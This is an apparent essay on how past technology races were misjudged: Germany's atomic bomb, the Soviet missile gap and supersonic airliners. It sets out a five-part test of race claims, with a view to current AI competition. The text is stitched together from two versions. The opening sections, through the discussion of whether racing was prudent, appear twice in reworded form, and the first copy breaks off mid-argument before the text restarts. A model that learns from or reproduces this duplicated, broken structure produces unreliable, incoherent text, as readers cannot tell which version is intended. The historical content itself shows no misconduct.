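# How past technology races were misjudged, and what that means for forecasting AI competition

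## What a race claim says, and how to check it afterwards

In a technology race, two or more countries or companies try to reach the same technical goal first. Since 1939, governments and companies have declared many races, including over atomic bombs, long-range missiles, supersonic airliners, advanced computers, memory chips, clean energy, 5G mobile networks, quantum computers and, in the past decade, artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these declarations included a forecast of who would win and what winning would bring. We know how the older races turned out, so we can compare those forecasts with what happened.

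A *race claim* is a statement that two or more parties are competing to reach a technological goal first and that the order of arrival matters greatly. People who make such claims often state only half of this. In July 2025 President Donald Trump told an audience that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it". Axios complained in *AI's global race in the dark* that nobody had named a clear prize or a finish line. Chris Lehane, chief global affairs officer of the AI company OpenAI, had been more explicit that March, when he said, "Whoever ends up winning ends up building the AI rails for the world." He named a prize and implied that only the winner gets it.

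Spelled out in full, a race claim makes five assertions.

1. The rival is running. Another party is really spending money and effort to reach the goal.
2. The goal is reachable, at something like the date and cost the speaker has in mind.
3. The race measure tracks the goal. The *race measure* is the quantity people use to say who is ahead, such as an aircraft's top speed, a country's number of 5G base stations or the number of qubits (the basic units of information) in a quantum computer.
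4. The prize is large. The *prize* is the benefit that the speaker promises the winner: jobs, exports, military power.
5. The prize goes to whoever is first. This requires a *first-mover advantage*, a lasting benefit that comes from arriving first, as distinct from arriving with the better or cheaper product.

Any one of the five assertions can be false while the other four are true, and the full claim needs all five. Someone who gives each assertion an 80 per cent chance of being true if the ones above it are true should give the whole claim only about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). Which assertion is in doubt also matters for policy. A government that doubts whether its rival is racing needs spies or satellites to find out. If it doubts only that the prize goes to whoever is first, it can let others go ahead and then buy or copy the result.

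### Checking a claim after the event

The check for every case starts with quoting the claim and its date, and naming the person or body that made it and what they stood to gain if others believed it. The next step is to give the outcome and its date, and to say which of the five assertions failed, if any. People who stand to gain from a claim are sometimes right, but their interest is a reason to look for a second source. A claim without a date or a measure may be impossible to check, which is also worth recording.

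"Consequential" also needs a testable meaning, because almost every technology matters to somebody. A *consequential variable* is a factor that, looking back, made a large difference to economic, military or social outcomes. The test is to compare parties that differed on the variable, using an outcome people cared about before anyone declared a race, such as export earnings or the ability to survive an attack. If the leader and the laggard had similar outcomes, the variable was not consequential. If their outcomes differed widely, the next step is to ask whether something else could explain the difference. A reasonable minimum for a "large" difference is that the lead brought in at least as much as the parties spent to get it.

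Checking a claim afterwards shows whether it was right. Whether it was reasonable to act on depends on what people could have known at the time. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was, makes this hard to judge. Once the outcome is known, the clues that pointed to it look obvious and the clues that pointed elsewhere fade. The best protection is to judge a decision from documents written at the time, especially dissents. A correct dissent based on the same evidence shows that the right answer was available. If nobody reached that answer, it probably was not available.

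### Germany and the atomic bomb

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, that urged President Franklin Roosevelt to support American work on nuclear chain reactions. Both men feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Szilard and many of the scientists who later joined the American programme were refugees from Europe. They did not obviously stand to gain money or office from the claim, and they had good reason to fear Hitler.

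The Allies believed until shortly before Germany's surrender that it was trying to build an atomic bomb. Their evidence came in fragments, and they filled the gaps by assuming the worst, according to Preston's (2017) student thesis on Allied intelligence. Much of their fear came from the reputation of Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of quantum mechanics. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, his decision to stay in Germany kept the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, afraid that Germany would succeed.

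Germany had turned away from building a bomb in the first half of 1942. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) traces the decision through the records of the German Army Ordnance Office, which had run a small group of physicists, the "Uranium Club", since September 1939. In December 1941, with the Russian front going badly, an order went out to stop any research that would not produce results in time for use in the war. The army then handed the uranium work back to a civilian research council. According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, when Ordnance officers asked how soon they could expect a weapon, the scientists answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would take great resources and would not come soon. In June 1942 Heisenberg repeated his doubts to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear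 scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the end of the idea to that meeting. The Manhattan Project formally began two months later, in August 1942.

The German nuclear effort was much smaller than the Manhattan Project. Popp and colleagues put its whole budget at about 10 million marks, against 2 billion dollars for the Manhattan Project. The German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, and historians still disagree about how to describe their work. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, holds that whether they "tried" to build a bomb depends on the meaning of the word, because they did what they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues argue instead that Germany never started a bomb programme, since nobody there worked out how a bomb would function. Heisenberg did understand part of the problem, as his February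 1942 talk to senior officials, published in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995), showed that he knew the basics of how to obtain the explosive material. But both sides agree that the Nazi state never mounted a large programme, which is enough to check the race claim.

The other assertions hold up much better. The goal was reachable, as the first American test proved in July 1945, and the prize in military power was enormous. Being first gave the United States four years without a nuclear rival, until the Soviet test of August 1949. The Allies had no real race measure because they had almost nothing to count, which made it easier to rely on fear instead of evidence. The claim failed on the rival, Germany, which surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

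In 1942, the Allies could have judged it likely that Germany had no crash programme to build a bomb, but they could not have been sure. Popp and colleagues point out that German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain who had shown on paper in 1940 that a bomb was feasible, read this literature for the first few years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. But when Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, commented on one such paper in March 1944, he warned that the ignorance it displayed could be feigned. Popp and colleagues grant that no prudent intelligence officer would have taken the journals as conclusive.

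### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead between continents, in August 1957, and put the satellite Sputnik into orbit in October. On 7 November the Security Resources Panel (1957), a group of outside experts, gave President Dwight Eisenhower a secret report, usually called the Gaither Report after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. Eisenhower's government had asked mainly about civil defence, but the panel warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to strike the bombers of the US Strategic Air Command while the bombers were almost completely vulnerable. "The next two years seem to us critical," the members wrote. They asked for the first operational force of American ICBMs to grow from 80 to 600. Their most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and protecting the civilian population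 another $25 billion, at a time when the annual defence budget was $38 billion.

A month later, the intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (10 December 1957). They expected the Soviet Union to have up to 10 ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and judged that it could have 100 about a year after that and 500 within two or at most three years. Here is how that estimate and its successors compare with the missiles that entered service.

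| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected | Soviet ICBMs in service |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 10 by mid-1958 to mid-1959; 500 possible by mid-1960 to mid-1962 | none until about January 1960; two at the end of 1960 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 in mid-1961 | two to four |
| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961 | two to four |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at that date | about four |

Figures for Soviet missiles in service differ slightly between sources. Greg Thielmann, a former US intelligence official, gives two at the end of 1960 in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. RussianSpaceWeb lists the third pad at Plesetsk, the main base, as operational from July 1961. The Federation of American Scientists counts six launch facilities in all and cites a Western estimate of four missiles at the peak. All these counts are far below the February 1960 projection,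 which was at least 35 times too high. The United States put its first ICBM into service in September 1959 and never had fewer than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

Part of the error came from treating a possibility as a prediction. In *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities*, a CIA memorandum from February 1959, the analysts explained that they had no evidence of Soviet intentions and had arbitrarily chosen 100 and 500 missiles as yardsticks for how fast the Soviet Union *could* build. According to Thielmann, people in the public debate then compared the number of missiles the Soviets could deploy with the number the Americans planned to deploy. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the February 1960 estimate, the first to give a *probable* Soviet force, was still wildly off.

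The analysts' more serious mistake was in how they treated missing evidence. The same 1959 memorandum shows that they noticed Soviet test firings had come more slowly than they expected. In May 1958 they moved the date of the first operational missiles back by about six months. When further firings failed to appear, they left the date alone, partly because they had begun to suspect that the Soviets had a different philosophy of testing. In a 1968 review now in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Howard Stoertz describes the same habit. The estimators concluded that an absence of firm evidence of deployment did not mean an absence of deployment. That reasoning is sound on its own, but because they also firmly believed that Moscow must want a large force, almost nothing short of photographs could have changed their minds.

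The photographs came in 1961, and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reprints the September estimate that made the correction. According to the estimate, the Soviet leaders had chosen in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and to press on with a smaller successor. The choice makes sense because the first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, weighed about 280 tons at launch, ran on supercooled liquid oxygen and needed some ten hours to prepare from its normal state.

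Checking a race claim also means asking who gained from it. The Air Force, whose budget and role depended on the size of the threat, gave the highest figures. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the agencies' forecasts from a year earlier for mid-1961: 50 missiles from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force. John F. Kennedy, then running for president, said in October 1960 that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us in those very decisive weapons". Nikita Khrushchev also gained from exaggeration. He boasted that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages, and when his son asked him at the time why he did so, he answered that what counted was American belief in Soviet power. But interest doesn't explain everything here. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, drafted a note in February 1961 saying that his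 staff would rather have given no figures, but that with such a threat "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers". Even the Army and Navy's forecast, the lowest, was more than ten times the actual force of four. By the test of dissent, a much smaller force than the Air Force predicted was a respectable opinion in 1960, but no agency's forecast was as low as four.

As with the bomb, people were wrong mainly about the rival. The Soviet Union really was ahead in developing an ICBM, as the Gaither panel had written, but then chose not to race to deploy it. The goal was reachable, since the United States reached it. The number of ICBMs was a fair measure of the danger to bombers on unprotected airfields but a poor measure of Soviet striking power in general. The same September 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet shorter-range launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within reach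 of Europe, and the new evidence confirmed that figure. As for the prize, American analysts had expected a Soviet lead to matter for only a year or so, until American missiles were in hardened bases.

### Was it prudent to race anyway?

Defenders of both decisions reply that a government cannot wait for proof when its rival may be building such a weapon. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, treats both races as mistakes but still calls the scientists who urged the bomb programme in 1942 "surely right" given how little they knew.

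The reply rests on an expected-value calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is running and will succeed, *L* the loss if it succeeds alone, and *C* the cost of racing. If racing would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a hundred times worse than the cost of the Manhattan Project. Then a chance of just over one in a hundred was enough to justify racing, and no informed person in 1942 could have put the chance lower than that.

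I find three weak points in applying this, and they bite harder on the missile gap than on the bomb.

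## What a race claim says, and how to check it afterwards

A technology race is a contest in which two or more countries or companies try to reach the same technical goal first. Since 1939, governments and companies have declared races over atomic bombs, long-range missiles, supersonic airliners, advanced computers, memory chips, clean energy, 5G mobile networks, quantum computers and, in the past decade, artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these declarations included a forecast of who would win and what winning would bring. The outcomes of the older races are known, so anyone can compare them with the forecasts.

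A *race claim* is a statement that two or more parties are competing to reach a technological goal first and that the order of arrival matters greatly. People who make such claims often state only half of this. In July 2025 President Donald Trump told an audience that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it". Axios complained in *AI's global race in the dark* that nobody had named a clear prize or a finish line. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had been more specific that March: "Whoever ends up winning ends up building the AI rails for the world." He named a prize and implied that only the winner would get it.

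In full, a race claim contains five assertions.

1. The rival is running. Another party is really spending money and effort to reach the goal.
2. The goal is reachable, at something like the date and cost the speaker has in mind.
3. The race measure tracks the goal. The *race measure* is the quantity people use to say who is ahead, such as an aircraft's top speed, a country's number of 5G base stations or the number of qubits (the basic units of information) in a quantum computer.
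4. The prize is large. The *prize* is the benefit that the speaker promises the winner: jobs, exports, military power.
5. The prize goes to whoever is first. This requires a *first-mover advantage*, a lasting benefit that comes from arriving first, as distinct from arriving with the better or cheaper product.

The full claim is true only if all five assertions are, and any one of them can be false while the other four hold. Someone who gives each assertion an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones above it are true, should give the full claim only about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). The right policy also depends on which assertion is in doubt. A government that doubts whether its rival is racing needs spies or satellites. If it doubts only that the prize goes to whoever is first, it can let others go ahead and then buy or copy the result.

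### Checking a claim after the event

We check each claim by quoting it with its date, naming the person or body that made it, and stating what they stood to gain if others believed it. We then give the outcome and its date, and say which of the five assertions failed, if any. People who stand to gain from a claim are sometimes right, but their interest is a reason to look for a second source. A claim without a date or a measure may be impossible to check, and we record that too.

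"Consequential" also needs a testable meaning, because almost every technology matters to somebody. A *consequential variable* is a factor that, in hindsight, made a large difference to economic, military or social outcomes. Analysts can test a variable by choosing an outcome that people cared about before anyone declared a race, such as export earnings or the ability to survive an attack, and comparing parties that differed on the variable. If the leader and the laggard had similar outcomes, the variable was not consequential, even if people watched it closely. If their outcomes were very different, analysts still need to check whether something else could explain the difference. A reasonable minimum for a "large" difference is the cost of the race, so a lead that brought in less than the parties spent to get it would not qualify.

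Checking a claim shows whether it was correct, but not whether it was reasonable to act on, which depends on what people could have known at the time. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was, makes this hard to judge. Once the outcome is known, the clues that pointed to it look obvious and the clues that pointed elsewhere are easily forgotten. The best protection is to judge a decision from documents written at the time, especially dissents. The right answer was available if someone with the same evidence reached it then, and probably was not if no one did.

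### Germany and the atomic bomb

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter urging President Franklin Roosevelt to support American work on nuclear chain reactions, out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard had helped write it. Szilard and many of the scientists who later joined the American programme were refugees from Europe. They stood to gain no obvious money or office by warning of a German bomb, and they had good reason to fear Hitler.

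The Allies believed until shortly before Germany's surrender that it was trying to build an atomic bomb. Their evidence came in fragments, and they assumed the worst case, according to a student thesis (Preston, 2017). Werner Heisenberg's reputation counted for a lot. He was a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of quantum mechanics, and according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, his work for the Nazi government kept the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, afraid that Germany would succeed.

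Germany had turned away from a bomb in the first half of 1942. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) follows the decision through the records of the German Army Ordnance Office, which had run a small group of physicists, the "Uranium Club", since the outbreak of war. In December 1941, with the Russian front going badly, the order went out to stop any research that would not produce results in time for use in the war. The army then handed the uranium work back to a civilian research council. According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, when Ordnance officers asked the scientists how soon they could expect a weapon, they said a bomb was possible in principle but would take great resources and would not come soon. In June 1942 Heisenberg voiced his doubts about a bomb to a delegation under Albert Speer, the armaments minister. The Max Planck Society's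 *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the end of the bomb idea to that meeting. The Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942.

Germany spent far less on nuclear research than the United States. Popp and colleagues put the whole German nuclear budget at about 10 million marks and the Manhattan Project at 2 billion dollars. The German physicists never achieved a chain reaction and, as the Nuclear Museum notes, had no method of enriching uranium. Historians still disagree about whether their work counts as an attempt to build a bomb. Mark Walker, a leading historian of the subject, holds that the answer depends on what "tried" means, because the scientists did what they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reject this and argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, since nobody there worked out how a bomb would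 function. Heisenberg did know the basics of how to obtain the explosive material, as his talk to senior officials in February 1942 shows (Heisenberg and Cassidy 1995, *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*). But both sides agree that the Nazi state never mounted a large programme, which is enough to check the race claim.

The other assertions were much more accurate. The goal was reachable, as the first American test proved in July 1945, and the military power at stake was enormous. Being first gave the United States four years without a nuclear rival, until the Soviet test of August 1949. The Allies had no real measure of the race because they had almost nothing to count. The claim was wrong about the rival, Germany, which surrendered in May 1945, two months before there was a bomb to use against it.

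Some of this was visible at the time. Popp and colleagues point out that German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain who had helped to show on paper in 1940 that a bomb was feasible, read this literature for the first few years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. But when Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, commented on one such paper in March 1944, he warned that the ignorance in it could be a deliberate deception. Popp and colleagues grant that no prudent intelligence officer would have taken the journals as conclusive. The Allies could therefore have judged in 1942 that a German crash programme was unlikely, but they could not have been sure.

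### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a warhead from one continent to another, and in October it put the satellite Sputnik into orbit. On 7 November a panel of outside experts gave President Dwight Eisenhower a secret report, usually called the Gaither Report after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither (Security Resources Panel, 1957). The government had asked mainly about ways to protect civilians, but the panel warned that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to attack with ICBMs, against which the bombers of the US Strategic Air Command would be almost defenceless. "The next two years seem to us critical," the panel wrote. It recommended increasing the first operational force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Its most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and protecting civilians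 another $25 billion, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion.

A month later, in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a joint estimate of 10 December, the intelligence agencies expected up to 10 Soviet ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 about a year after that and 500 within two or at most three years. According to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), they had earlier expected the first missiles in 1960 or 1961, which turned out to be the better forecast. The table compares the estimates with the missiles that entered service.

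| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected | Soviet ICBMs in service |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 10 by mid-1958 to mid-1959; 500 possible by mid-1960 to mid-1962 | none until about January 1960; two at the end of 1960 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 in mid-1961 | two to four |
| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961 | two to four |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at that date | about four |

Sources differ slightly on how many Soviet missiles were in service. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann, a former staff member of the Senate intelligence committee, gives two at the end of 1960. RussianSpaceWeb's list of launch pads shows the third pad at Plesetsk, the main base, becoming operational in July 1961. The Federation of American Scientists counts six launch facilities in all and cites a Western estimate of four missiles at the peak. All these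 counts are far below the February 1960 projection, which was at least 35 times too high. The United States put its first ICBM into service in September 1959 and never had fewer than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

Part of the error came from treating a possibility as a prediction. In a February 1959 memorandum, *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities*, CIA analysts explained that they had no evidence of Soviet intentions and had picked 100 and 500 missiles arbitrarily, as yardsticks for how fast the Soviet Union *could* build. According to Thielmann, people in the public debate then compared the number of missiles the Soviets could deploy with the number the Americans planned to deploy. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the February 1960 estimate, the first to give a *probable* Soviet force, was still very inaccurate.

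The more serious problem was how the analysts treated missing evidence. The 1959 memorandum shows that they noticed Soviet test firings were coming more slowly than expected. In May 1958 they pushed their estimated date for the first operational missiles back by about six months. When further firings did not appear, they left the date alone, partly because they had begun to suspect that the Soviets followed a different philosophy of testing. Howard Stoertz, who reviewed the episode in a 1968 paper now in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), describes the same habit. The estimators concluded that an absence of firm evidence of deployment did not mean an absence of deployment. That reasoning is sound, but because they also firmly believed that Moscow must want a large force, almost nothing except photographs could have changed their minds.

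The photographs came from CORONA, the first American spy satellite. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates its first success to August 1960 and the definitive proof to a mission in late 1961. The September 1961 estimate, which the State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), made the correction. It concluded that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and to press on with a smaller successor. The choice makes sense given the drawbacks of the first Soviet ICBM, the R-7. It weighed about 280 tons at launch, needed some ten hours to prepare from its normal state, and ran on liquid oxygen, which crews could not leave in its tanks for long.

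The checking rule also covers who gained from the claim. The Air Force, which as Thielmann notes drew institutional benefits from a large Soviet threat, gave the highest figures. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the agencies' forecasts from a year earlier of Soviet missile numbers in mid-1961. The Army and Navy had expected 50, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. John F. Kennedy, then running for president, said in October 1960 that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us in those very decisive weapons". The rival gained too. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and told his son that what counted was American belief in Soviet power.

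Self-interest does not fully explain these estimates. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, drafted a note in February 1961 saying that his staff would rather have given no figures, but that with such a threat "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers". Even the lowest estimate, from the Army and Navy, was more than ten times too high. Their dissent shows that a much smaller force was a respectable opinion in 1960, but nobody had estimated four, the actual number.

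As with the bomb, people were mainly wrong about the rival. The Soviet Union was ahead in developing an ICBM, as the Gaither panel had written, but then chose not to race to deploy them. The goal was reachable, since the United States reached it. The number of ICBMs was a fair measure of the danger to bombers on unprotected airfields but a poor measure of overall Soviet striking power, because it left out shorter-range launchers. The September 1961 estimate put the number of those at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of Europe, and the new evidence supported that figure. As for the prize, American analysts had expected a Soviet lead to matter only briefly, until the United States had missiles in hardened bases.

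### Was it prudent to race anyway?

Defenders of both decisions reply that a government cannot wait for proof when a rival may be building such a weapon. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, treats both races as mistakes but accepts this argument for the bomb, calling the scientists who urged the bomb programme in 1942 "surely right" given how little they knew.

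To put the reply in numbers, let *p* be the chance that the rival is racing and will succeed, *L* the loss if it succeeds alone, and *C* the cost of racing. If racing would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a hundred times worse than the cost of the Manhattan Project. Then any *p* above one in a hundred would have justified the project, and few informed people in 1942 would have put *p* lower than that.

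But *C* covers more than money. The Bulletin's article argues that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward and gave Soviet spies something to steal, and that the American missile programme hastened the arrival of a world in which a president has minutes to respond to a warning. It is hard to say how much of the second effect the Gaither panel caused, because the United States already planned a force of 80 ICBMs. The government first responded to the panel by ordering a series of further reports, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

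The value of *p* also changes as evidence comes in, so a decision to start a project does not settle whether to continue it. Popp and colleagues observe that by 1944 the Manhattan Project had grown too large to stop, and after Germany's surrender the war against Japan was another reason to go on.

A government that would otherwise race saves the cost of racing, *C*, if it learns in time that its rival is not racing. If the chance that the rival is racing is *p*, certain knowledge is worth up to (1 − *p*) × *C*, or $1.8 billion when *p* is one in ten and *C* is $2 billion. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos to find out how far the Germans had got, and it found no trace of even a preliminary stage of a bomb. The Gaither panel admitted to having "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and asked for better intelligence even at some risk.

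Prudence also supports some of the panel's proposals better than others. Getting bombers into the air within minutes of a warning guarded against existing Soviet bombers as well as missiles, most of which had not been built. The increase from 80 ICBMs to 600 was meant to match a Soviet force that the panel wrongly expected.

### Choosing the cases

Both of these races are famous because the alarm was false, and studying only famous false alarms would mislead. Even if the loudest voices in every one of them had a financial interest, this would not make financial interest a sign of error, because true alarms may have come from people with a financial interest just as often. To find out, we would have to compare the false alarms with true ones.

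In the 1960s, within a few years of the missile gap, American intelligence underestimated how hard its rival was racing. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the agency's estimators failed to recognise the sacrifices that Soviet leaders would make to match or exceed American missile deployments. Memory chips and clean energy are also among the cases because the rivals there were real and the stakes high. The cases also include supersonic airliners, Japan's Fifth Generation computers, 5G and quantum computing. Civilian races are easier to check in one respect. Governments hid their bombs and missiles, but the builders of airliners and phone networks advertise theirs, so observers seldom have to guess whether a rival is racing. When a claim about a civilian race fails, the fault is therefore more likely to lie in one of the other four assertions.

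## Supersonic airliners, 1956 to today

A supersonic transport (SST) is an airliner that flies faster than sound, or Mach 1, which is about 760 miles per hour at sea level. Only two types have carried paying passengers. Air France and British Airways flew the Anglo-French Concorde at about Mach 2 from 1976 to 2003, and the Soviet Union flew the Tupolev Tu-144 on a few dozen passenger trips in the late 1970s. The United States spent nearly a billion dollars on a third, the Boeing 2707, and canceled it in 1971 before Boeing had finished a prototype. The governments' biggest mistake was overestimating the market for supersonic airliners.

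### How the programmes set one another off

The British government set up a committee to study supersonic airliners in 1956, and Soviet designers began work a few years later. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), which regulated civil flying, began funding research in 1960. Najeeb Halaby, who took over the agency in early 1961, wanted an American aircraft and did not want to share one. He turned down several British proposals for a joint project and told Congress that April that the United States wanted to get there "ahead of our competitors". *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) argues that this aloofness helped drive the British and French together. In November 1962 they agreed to develop Concorde jointly.

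On 15 November Halaby sent President John F. Kennedy a memorandum headed "Race to the Supersonic Transport". He warned that a successful Concorde would end American leadership in civil aircraft, eliminate more than 50,000 American jobs and perhaps leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers for supersonic military aircraft. He added that a president might even have to fly in a foreign aeroplane. Kennedy took the contest personally, and Halaby later remembered him saying of the French president, "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle."

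The next push came from Juan Trippe, the president of Pan American World Airways, which flew nearly all the international routes of American airlines. In the spring of 1963 he told officials that he meant to place a "protective order" for six Concordes, although he would have preferred larger and faster American aircraft. Halaby urged him to wait until Kennedy had announced an American programme, but Pan Am made its order public on 4 June 1963. The next day a furious Kennedy told the graduating class of the Air Force Academy that the United States would build an SST "superior to that being built in any other country in the world". As Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* notes, a committee under Vice President Lyndon Johnson had recommended the programme several days earlier, so the order probably hurried the decision more than it caused it. Kennedy told Congress that the government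 would pay no more than $750 million.

Pan Am's order was weaker evidence that airlines wanted Concorde than Kennedy took it to be. Trippe, who placed the order, told a government committee in 1966 that it was "a sort of an insurance program" in case the American aircraft came late. He mainly wanted to avoid being without a supersonic aircraft if his competitors had one.

*The Supersonic Transport*, a case history written in the 1970s, compares this sequence to the strategic arms race. The Americans dominated the market for ordinary long-distance jets, so the Europeans planned a faster aircraft, and the Americans then felt obliged to plan one faster still. The officials involved seemed to know that the technology was premature, but saw no way out of the competition.

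The Soviet programme had less effect on American decisions than the Cold War setting suggests. Soviet prestige worried Washington in early 1963, according to the State Department's published record, but Horwitch found that no senior official seriously feared the Tu-144 as a competitor for aircraft sales. The Soviets watched Concorde closely. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* describes how an agent apparently passed the KGB a complete set of Concorde blueprints. The first Tu-144 flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde, but the lead was of little use. In June 1973 a Tu-144 broke up at the Paris Air Show and killed 14 people, and passenger service began only in November 1977, almost two years after Concorde's.

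### What forecasters expected and what airlines bought

Since an SST cost several times as much to develop as an ordinary airliner, the programme made sense only if airlines bought a great many. An FAA official said that the government would recover its money after 300 sales. In 1965 a Pentagon task force under the economist Stephen Enke expected airlines to buy a little over 100 American SSTs by 1985 if sonic booms kept the aircraft off some routes, and thought that Concorde would take about a quarter of those sales. On those figures, the government would not recover its money. People kept using higher numbers, and witnesses who testified to Congress in 1970 worked out the effects of a fleet of 500.

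| Aircraft | Orders or forecasts | Number built | Passenger service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde | 74 options from 16 airlines in the late 1960s | 20 | 14 aircraft, flown by two state-owned airlines |
| Boeing 2707 | 122 orders from 26 airlines by 1971; 100-odd sales by 1985 in Enke's forecast | None | None |
| Tu-144 | Many more than the Soviets built | 16 or 17 | 55 passenger flights |

Sources differ on how many supersonic airliners were built. American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde Jet* gives 16 Concordes, which leaves out four prototype and pre-production aircraft. For the Tu-144, the National Archives' *What Happened to the American SST?* gives 16 and Invention & Technology gives 17.

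Airlines' orders were the closest thing to a measure of the race that was backed by money, and officials on both sides of the Atlantic quoted them constantly. But airlines could reserve delivery positions very cheaply. When Congress ended the American programme, it refunded the $58.5 million that airlines had put down for positions on 122 aircraft. That was about $480,000 each, a little over 1 per cent of an estimated price that had climbed to nearly $40 million. An airline that feared its competitors might go supersonic would pay that much for insurance even if it doubted the aircraft would ever make a profit.

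The collapse of the American programme was also an unusually clear test of first-mover advantage. From 1971 Concorde had no American competitor, and the Tu-144 had no customers outside the Soviet Union. If being first mattered as much as Halaby had said, Concorde should have taken the market. Britain and France spent at least $3.5 billion developing it and sold it only to British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, which paid far below the list price for some of their aircraft.

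### The warnings on file in 1963

The government knew much of the case against the SST before it committed itself. Kennedy's proposal to Congress used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had concluded that there was "no economic justification for an SST program". Even the manufacturers bidding for the contract could make only a marginal case that the aircraft would compete with large subsonic jets. Kennedy himself listed three dangers in his message to Congress, all of which came true within six years: engineers might fail to overcome the technical problems, the aircraft might not pay, and its sonic booms might disturb the public too much.

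The State Department had meanwhile asked American ambassadors what losing the race would do to the country's image, and their replies were mixed. George Kennan, then ambassador to Yugoslavia and an architect of American policy towards the Soviet Union, objected to the question. He thought it a matter of "supreme unimportance" whether Americans could fly to Paris in two hours instead of six, and disliked presenting competition with the Soviet Union as a sporting contest. In April 1963 the department advised the government to concentrate on a safe aircraft that would pay its way rather than shorten the schedule simply to "win". Halaby replied in May that if the United States built no SST, the world would assume that it lacked the technology and the money. That was plausible in 1963, but after American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, it was hard to argue that the country's reputation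 for technology depended on an airliner.

In August 1963 Kennedy asked Eugene Black, a former president of the World Bank, and the industrialist Stanley Osborne to review the programme's finances. They supported an American supersonic airliner and thought that abandoning it might endanger the aircraft industry. But they called it "dangerous, technically and economically" to tie the American schedule to Concorde's. They argued that a better aircraft arriving two or three years after Concorde would still capture most of the world market.

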